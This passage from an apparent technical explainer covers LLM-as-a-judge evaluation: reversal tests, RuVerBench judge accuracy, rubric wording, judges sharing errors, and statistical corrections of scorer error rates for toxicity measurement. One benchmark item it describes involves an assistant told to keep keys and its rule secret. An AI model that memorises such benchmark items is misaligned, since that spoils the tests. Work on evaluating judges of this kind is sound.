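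This result doesn't prove much by itself, because even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable. Some requirements are harder to meet than others. If 95% of responses are polite but only 5% give the exact dose, anyone who sees just those two criteria, and not the responses, can guess most of the verdicts.

The reversal tests are more worrying. Bagaria and colleagues kept the conversation and response the same but reversed the meaning of the criterion, so that a pass should become a fail and vice versa. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from Llama. A judge that ignored the text and answered "no" at random 90% of the time would change its verdict in 18% of cases. When the researchers kept the criterion and reversed the response instead, the judge correctly changed its verdict in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

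Some of the reversals may have been faulty. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote them, although the researchers checked them by hand. For example, the opposite of "tells the patient to see a doctor" could be "tells the patient to stay at home", and a response that mentions neither should fail both. Such cases could explain part of the result, but they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

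The judge is also a small model from 2024, and there seems to be no equivalent reversal test on a strong current judge. The nearest evidence is a single example in *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026). One HealthBench criterion passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on its lowest reasoning setting, both passed a response that contained only follow-up questions. Haiku returned "met" even though its explanation correctly stated that the response failed. Luna passed the researchers' check after they raised its reasoning effort by one step.

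The criterion in that example was precise, but a response met it by avoiding something. A developer could instead ask the judge "Does the response request more information?" and have the program count a "yes" as a fail. The judge would then only have to report what is in the text.

### How well strong judges apply clear items

Strong judges can apply clear criteria about as well as people can. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 yes-or-no items. Each item is a single requirement for a research report or for the record of an AI agent's work on a coding task. The reports average about 7,000 tokens and the coding records about 49,000. Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Each judge's score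 is its balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of item.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

Llama 3.1 8B barely beat guessing on research reports. It is about the same size and age as the judge Bagaria and colleagues tested, so their result may well be typical of such models. But Qwen3.5-9B is hardly larger and reached 88.1%, so a fixed threshold of 14 or 32 billion parameters is already out of date. Qwen3.5-9B's lower score on coding records suggests that long texts are still a problem for a small judge.

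Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Some, for example, required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. Because the judges weren't tested on the removed criteria, the scores measure how accurately they apply clear criteria, but not how much the clarity improved their accuracy.

Even on these clear items, the judges typically erred by treating partial evidence as enough or by adding requirements that weren't in the criterion. In one case, an assistant was given hidden instructions to keep certain keys secret and not to mention the rule. It refused to reveal a key but gave the rule as its reason. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its instructions, and it answered yes because the key was still secret.

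A general instruction to be strict did not reliably correct such mistakes. On the coding records, a prompt that required criteria to be explicitly and completely met raised Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6, the best of the six judges in this test, by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi's drop shows that strong models can be sensitive too. The test used only about 170 coding items, so changes of two or three points could be due to chance.

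#### One item at a time or several

Checking items separately is safer when the text is long. On the coding records, every judge that Peng and colleagues tested became less accurate once a call contained four or five items, often by ten points or more. On research reports, the changes were small and went in both directions. Accuracy probably drops on the coding records because the evidence for each item is scattered through a long series of edits, tool calls and failed attempts.

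For shorter texts, sending the judge the whole rubric at once may be good enough. Rao and Callison-Burch tried both methods with recent judges on texts mostly under about 1,100 words, and their main conclusions didn't change. Sending the whole rubric cut the cost of two of the three language models by about 45%. But GPT-4o and Llama did much worse with batches in a test by Huynh and colleagues, so a developer with an older judge should first test whether it scores reliably this way.

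Separate calls can be expensive for long texts because the program resends the text each time. Five separate checks of a 49,000-token record use about 245,000 input tokens, compared with about 49,000 for one call. A developer could save money by using separate calls only for the most important rubric items.

### Why agreement between judges does not show validity

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an answer warns patients about alcohol, and writes the rubric item as "The answer contains the word 'alcohol'." The item is so clear that every judge will give the same verdicts. But it checks for the word instead of the warning, so they will all pass "Alcohol is fine" and fail "Avoid wine, beer and spirits."

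Real judges also share errors. Rao and Callison-Burch gave the same criteria to the decision model Jev, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and compared them on seven sets of texts with graded scales. The table gives a weighted κ, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

| Texts | Judges with each other | Judges with human labels | One human rater with the others |
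|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns of a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Dialogue replies (PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with people on all seven sets, and still did when Perplexity's decision model replaced Jev. A developer who saw only the second column would greatly overestimate the judges' accuracy. However, noisy human labels could produce this pattern even with good judges. On four of the sets, the judges agreed with people slightly more than one person agreed with the others.

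Noise is a less convincing explanation for the essay scores. In the human labels, 36.3% of the scores are in the top two of five levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three language models. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, such as how many mistakes a top essay may contain. If so, the raters and the judges applied the same criteria differently. But missing conventions can't be the whole explanation, because Perplexity's model was given the same criteria and came within half a point of the human raters' accuracy when it rated essays on an ordered scale.

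A mismatch between rubrics can have a similar effect. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge that used Amazon's one-sentence definitions with people who used a more detailed rubric for interpreting interviews. The judge's scores followed the broad differences between models but often differed from human ratings on individual excerpts, particularly where the meaning wasn't literal.

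The judges also shared their most confident mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of cases, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. On the sets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of the 72 texts, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions.

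Strong judges share fewer errors on clear yes-or-no items. On RuVerBench, the errors of leading judges overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low. That is still more than chance would produce. Two judges that each got 8% of the items wrong independently would both be wrong on only about 4% of the items that either missed. A vote among several judges can therefore remove some mistakes, but not the ones they share. Yang and colleagues found that mixing judges from different model families didn't make their errors independent.

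#### When clarification raises only the agreement between judges

A simple model shows how clearer wording can make judges agree more without making them more accurate. Let a judge's score be

$$S = Q + C + E$$

where $Q$ is quality as people understand it, $C$ is an error that all the judges share and $E$ is an error specific to one judge. If the three parts are independent, with variances $q$, $c$ and $e$, the correlations are

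$$r_{\text{judges}} = \frac{q+c}{q+c+e} \qquad r_{\text{people}} = \sqrt{\frac{q}{q+c+e}}$$

Suppose $q$ and $c$ are both 1 and $e$ is 0.5. Two judges then correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.63 with people. Someone then clarifies a vague clause, but chooses a reading that the human raters didn't have in mind. The judges' individual error $e$ falls to 0.1 because they all use the same reading, while their shared error $c$ rises to 1.4. The correlation between judges rises to 0.96, but their correlation with people stays at 0.63.

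Han and Kim found this pattern in a large experiment. They split each rubric into clauses, identified the clauses that five recent judges disagreed on most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without using human labels. As a control, Opus rewrote the same number of other clauses in the same way.

On SummEval's news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement between the judges from an α of 0.577 to 0.646. The control rewrites left it at 0.572, so the gain came from choosing the right clauses and not just from adding detail. But agreement with the experts didn't measurably change, going from a τ of 0.501 to 0.494. It was slightly higher with the control rewrites, at 0.516, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

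Clarifying the rubric didn't consistently make the judges' scores more repeatable either. On the same summaries, scores from GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite changed less often between runs with the new wording, while scores from Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 changed more often.

On medical conversations and chatbot dialogues, rewriting the criteria had no clear effect even on agreement between judges. The medical result is weak evidence because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the items. Three of the five judges were Claude models, including Opus 5.5, which also did the rewriting and may have favoured wording that Claude models interpret alike.

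Van der Kuil and colleagues looked for items on which the models disagreed with people, so the human judgments showed what each repair should achieve. Disagreement between judges, by contrast, can show where a clause is unclear but not which meaning is right. Han and Kim recommend using it to find the unclear clauses, then consulting the original instructions or a small set of human labels to decide what they should mean.

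### Which kinds of clarity help

The most useful addition to a rubric is usually information that the human raters had but the AI judge was not given. This might be a rule about quoted slurs for toxicity, or a description or example of a top-scoring essay for essay grading. Such details matter less for a clearer criterion such as sentiment. If nobody knows how the raters decided borderline cases, a more detailed prompt may only replace their standard with the prompt writer's.

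Yes-or-no items that each ask one question are a good default for facts that a judge can find in the text. They work best when "yes" means that something is present and the item defines how to score a partial answer. Partial credit is worth including only if the rubric's author can describe the middle level. No scoring range is best for everything, so a developer who needs a graded score should spend more effort describing the levels than choosing between 5 and 100 points.

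How much a clearer rubric helps depends on the judge model. A strong current model can apply a clear item to a long report about as accurately as a person, and specific corrections fix its remaining errors better than a general instruction to be strict. With an older small model, a longer rubric can make no difference or even make the verdicts worse. A quick test is to reverse a few criteria. If the verdicts stay the same, the judge isn't applying the criteria, and the developer should replace it before rewriting the rubric again.

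A clearer rubric also helps less where people disagree about values. A precise rule about reclaimed slurs may make five AI judges agree, but it won't settle the disagreement between people.

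## Checking a scorer against human labels and correcting its errors

A developer has people label a sample of a particular chatbot's outputs to find out how often a scorer is wrong on them, because the scorer's results on a public benchmark don't show this. The developer can then use the same labels to correct the scorer's counts.

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies a month and 1% of them are toxic. A toxicity classifier catches 90% of the toxic replies (its true-positive rate) and wrongly flags 2% of the non-toxic ones (its false-positive rate).

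| | Toxic | Not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 | 2,880 |
| Passed | 100 | 97,020 | 97,120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The classifier flags 2.88% of the replies, and only about 31% of its flags are right. Most are wrong because there are 99 times as many harmless replies as toxic ones, so even a 2% error rate on harmless replies produces more false flags than correct ones. A developer who reported the flag rate as the toxicity rate would overstate toxicity almost threefold. In practice the developer sees only the last column of the table and has to estimate the rest.

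### Sampling and labelling outputs

The human-labeled sample should come from the outputs the scorer will evaluate in use, with the same mix of users, languages and lengths. Random sampling is simplest, but 1,000 random replies would contain only about ten toxic ones. If the classifier caught nine of the ten, its true-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

Another way to spend 1,000 labels is to draw 500 replies from those the classifier flagged and 500 from those it passed. The flagged half would contain about 156 toxic replies. The developer then has to weight each half by its real size, because flagged replies are half of the sample but under 3% of the chatbot's output. If 156 flagged replies and one passed reply turn out to be toxic, the estimated toxicity rate is

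$$0.0288 \times \frac{156}{500} + 0.9712 \times \frac{1}{500} = 1.1\%$$

This sample is still weak evidence about missed toxicity, because its 500 passed replies would include no toxic ones about 60% of the time. The developer can search for more misses by adding passed replies that scored just below the cut-off or that a different scorer flagged, and recording how likely each reply was to be chosen.

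At least two people should label each reply without seeing the scorer's verdict or each other's labels, and the developer should measure their agreement before testing any scorer. When few replies meet a criterion, the developer should use a chance-corrected measure such as κ, because two people who each called a random 1% of replies toxic would agree about 98% of the time. If κ is low, the rubric probably needs revising before any scorer is tested.

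Human mistakes also matter more when toxicity is rare. If about 1% of replies are toxic, a person who wrongly marks one harmless reply in 100 as toxic would roughly double the apparent toxicity rate, so a third person should recheck every reply that either labeller marked as toxic.

### Choosing a cut-off and reporting both errors

The developer should choose the scorer, prompt and cut-off using one part of the labelled data and measure the error rates on another. A cut-off that did best on 200 replies did so partly by luck, and the developer can't tell how much by testing it on the same replies.

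A perfect result on a small test is only weak evidence of a low error rate. If the classifier flags none of 300 harmless replies, its false-positive rate could still be 1%. For this chatbot, that would mean about as many false flags as there are toxic replies.

The best cut-off depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose a lower cut-off raises the true-positive rate from 90% to 98% but also raises the false-positive rate from 2% to 10%. The table compares toxicity screening with a consistency check on 100,000 answers, 10% of which contain an unsupported claim. For simplicity, both scorers have the same error rates.

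| | Toxicity (1% bad) | Consistency (10% bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, higher cut-off | 100 | 1,000 |
| Missed, lower cut-off | 20 | 200 |
| False flags, higher cut-off | 1,980 | 1,800 |
| False flags, lower cut-off | 9,900 | 9,000 |
| Extra false flags per extra error caught | 99 | 9 |

With the lower cut-off, a toxicity filter that blocks flagged replies would block 99 more harmless replies for each extra toxic reply it caught. Many of the harmless replies might be quoted abuse or reclaimed slurs, so a general chatbot would usually do better with the higher cut-off. The lower one makes sense if the users are children, or if flagged replies go to a person or a stronger judge. Catching a wrong dose in a summary of a medicine leaflet is worth nine false alarms.

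The developer should report both error rates, instead of plain accuracy, and the number of labels behind each.

### Correcting a measured rate

Let $\theta$ be the real toxicity rate, $t$ the true-positive rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and $p$ the share of replies that the classifier flags. Flags come from toxic replies that it catches and harmless replies that it flags by mistake:

$$p = \theta t + (1-\theta) f$$

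Subtracting $f$ from both sides gives $p - f = \theta(t - f)$, so

$$\theta = \frac{p - f}{t - f} = \frac{0.0288 - 0.02}{0.90 - 0.02} = 0.01$$

This recovers the 1%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

With these error rates, the flag rate overstates toxicity when fewer than one reply in six is toxic and understates it when more than one in six is. It also understates improvements. If a developer halves the chatbot's toxicity from 2% to 1%, the flag rate falls by less than a quarter, from 3.76% to 2.88%.

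The labelled set can contain a larger share of toxic replies than the chatbot normally writes. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the scorer's two error rates are the same on both sets. But if the developer chose which replies to label based on whether the classifier flagged them, the error rates need the weighting described above.

### Why the correction can be unstable

The formula divides by $t - f$, so it magnifies any error in the numerator when the scorer is weak. When $t - f$ is 0.88, the error grows only slightly. A scorer that flags 60% of toxic replies and 40% of harmless ones has a difference of 0.2, which multiplies the error by five.

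When toxicity is rare, the corrected toxicity rate depends mostly on the false-positive rate. If the developer measured the false-positive rate as 2.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would fall from 1% to 0.4%. A measurement of 1.5% would raise it to 1.6%, and one of 3% would make it negative, which is impossible. Measuring the true-positive rate as 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected rate only from 1% to 1.1%.

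The approximate variance of the corrected rate shows how much the size of the labelled set matters:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \theta^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of replies the classifier scored, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of toxic and harmless replies in the labelled set. Scoring more replies shrinks only the first term. The table gives approximate 95% margins for the example, with 100,000 scored replies and 1,000 human labels.

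| How the developer estimates the 1% | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correction formula, with error rates from 1,000 random labels | ±1.0 |
| Share of toxic replies among 1,000 random labels | ±0.6 |
| Random labels and classifier flags combined | ±0.5 |
| Labels on 500 flagged and 500 passed replies, weighted | ±0.3 |
| Correction formula, if the error rates were known exactly | ±0.1 |

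The correction does worse than counting the toxic replies in the labelled sample because it uses the labels only to measure the classifier's mistakes. It doesn't use the fact that about ten replies in 1,000 were labelled toxic.

The third row uses both kinds of evidence, as *prediction-powered inference* methods do. These methods start with the toxicity rate in the labelled sample and adjust it if the classifier flagged a different share of the sample than of all replies. For example, if it flagged 3.5% of the sample but 2.88% of all replies, the sample was probably a little more toxic than average, so the estimate should come down.

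Current judges may also be too inaccurate for correcting their scores to give a more precise result than just counting the human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For every judge, counting the same number of human labels would have given a more precise result than the correction. Even in the most favourable case, when half the outputs are bad, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was already accurate enough.

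### Error rates that differ between chatbots

Error rates measured on one chatbot may be wrong for another. Suppose 1% of a second chatbot's replies are also toxic, but it often quotes abuse in order to condemn it, so the classifier flags 5% of its harmless replies. In total, the classifier flags 5.85% of its replies. Correcting that figure with the first chatbot's error rates gives a toxicity rate of 4.4%, more than four times the real one.

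This kind of mistake can even reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges mark two models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. But one judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma ($t - f = 0.09$) than for Qwen ($t - f = 0.38$).

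| Estimate using Mistral Large | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points |
|---|---|
| Real difference | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 (interval from −63.5 to +52.8) |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 |

Correcting with shared error rates made the result worse than no correction, and the confidence interval lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Using separate error rates avoided that false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. Only prediction-powered inference identified the right winner, though it overestimated the lead.

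On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge assessed the two models. Applying the same correction to both still turned a near-tie into an 8.9-point lead for Qwen. A developer comparing two chatbots should therefore label outputs from both. Fiedler also recommends reporting whether a rate is corrected, which model's outputs were labeled and how uncertain the error rates are. If the judge is poor, the developer should make a weaker claim, because no correction formula will make the result reliable.

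### Certifying that a rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer needs to know only whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses a small human-labelled set and a large set labelled only by an AI judge. If a model's failure rate is at or above the limit, the test aims to have at most a 5% chance of certifying it.

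The test first converts the limit $\alpha$ into the flag rate expected from a model exactly at the limit, $\alpha' = f + (t-f)\alpha$. It then subtracts a safety margin, which grows when there are fewer labels. The model passes if its flag rate is below

$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n} + \alpha^2\,\frac{t(1-t)}{m_1} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

For a toxicity limit of 2%, $\alpha'$ is 3.76%. With 1,000 random labels (10 toxic and 990 harmless), the threshold is 2.97%, so the example chatbot passes with its flag rate of 2.88%. With 500 labels, the threshold drops to 2.65% and the chatbot fails.

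The test assumes that the human labels are correct, that both sets are random samples of the same model's outputs, and that the judge flags bad outputs more often than good ones. The developer must also choose the judge using separate data. Feng and colleagues' theorem adds an error term to the 5% limit that disappears only as the samples grow, although they describe the limit as guaranteed for finite samples. The guarantee is therefore approximate with ten toxic replies, and they warn that it is less precise for rare failures.

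Whether the judge helps depends on its accuracy. With a failure limit of 25%, a true failure rate of 15%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged outputs, human labels alone would certify the model about 79% of the time. According to the paper's formulas, adding a judge that makes each kind of error 5% of the time would raise this to 99%. A judge with 10% error rates would raise it only to 82%, and one with 20% error rates would lower it to 42%.

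The scorer must be even better when toxicity is rare. The classifier would have to flag fewer than about 0.45% of harmless replies, instead of 2%, for the example chatbot to be certified as under 2% toxic more often than with human labels alone.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on Jigsaw comments and on tweets labelled for hate speech. Two small language models classified the texts and larger models judged their answers, so these tests certified how often a toxicity classifier was wrong rather than how toxic a chatbot was. A third test came closer to assessing a chatbot, using human safety labels for answers by Alpaca 7B, an early chatbot. False certifications stayed near 5%, and with good judges the method certified acceptable models considerably more often than human labels alone did. Prediction-powered inference usually did better still. The researchers defend their method by arguing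 that it makes the judge's error rates explicit, which helps a developer decide whether to replace the judge.

One example shows the danger of a tiny labelled set. A classifier was wrong on 41% of tweets, above the limit of 30%. In a sample of 25 labelled tweets, the judge happened to flag 9 of the classifier's 17 correct answers, which suggested a false-positive rate of 53%. This raised the threshold $\alpha'$ to 67%. The judge's actual flag rate of 45% was well below that, so the test wrongly certified the classifier. Counting the human labels would have given the right answer.

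### Limiting the judge's plausible error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate using constrained maximum likelihood. This method finds the failure rate and the two judge error rates that together make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, considering only error rates that the human labels make plausible. For example, if the judge caught 9 of 10 toxic replies, the method restricts the true-positive rate to between 71% and 94%, a range that has a 75% probability of containing the real value under the method's assumptions.

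The restriction makes the estimate vary less when labels are scarce, but biases it if the real error rate lies outside the range. Like the certification test, the method needs correct pass-or-fail labels and random samples from one model. It also uses the same labels both to set the ranges and to make the estimate, which the paper's theory does not cover.

A second version sorts outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence, estimates each group separately and assigns more human labels to the uncertain groups. The toxicity experiment again measured a small classifier's error rate on Jigsaw comments. The basic method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% and the grouped version by up to about 23%. On the Alpaca answers, the reductions were about 9% and 30%.

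Those gains are over other methods that already combine human labels with a judge's verdicts, and the gain over human labels alone can be much larger. In a simulation with a failure rate of 50%, 10,000 judged outputs and a judge that made 10% errors of each kind, combining the verdicts with 50 human labels gave a mean squared error of 0.0018. The 50 labels alone would give 0.0050, and matching the combined estimate's accuracy without the judge would take about 136 labels.

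The correction performed much worse in simulations of rare failures. With a real failure rate of 1%, 100 labels and a nearly perfect judge (1% errors of each kind), the mean squared error was 0.0060, a typical error of almost eight percentage points. Counting the labels alone would typically be off by one point. The average estimate was 1.8%, so a few very inaccurate estimates must account for most of the error. A likely cause is that 100 random outputs contain no failures 37% of the time, which leaves the true-positive rate unmeasured. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, a safer way to use a small number of labels is to label more of the flagged replies and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

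### When the scorer or the chatbot changes

An update to the scorer can look like a change in the chatbot. If an update raises the classifier's false-positive rate from 2% to 3%, the example chatbot's flag rate rises from 2.88% to 3.87%. Correcting the new flag rate with the old error rates makes the chatbot's toxicity appear to have doubled to 2.1%, although its replies are the same.

The developer should therefore keep the scorer's exact version, prompt, settings and cut-off unchanged, and save them with every score. A hosted model can change without notice, as Perspective did, so rescoring the same set of texts on a schedule is also worthwhile.

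After any change to the scorer, the developer should rerun it on the human-labelled test set and measure both error rates again. Fiedler points out that this needs no new labels unless the criterion itself has changed. Comparing verdicts on the same replies before and after the update also shows which replies it affected. The developer then rescores the old outputs with the updated scorer before comparing them with new ones.

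For each new version of the chatbot, the developer needs people to label a fresh sample of replies. The new replies may be longer, politer or more likely to quote abuse, so the old labelled replies can't show how often the scorer is wrong on the new ones.
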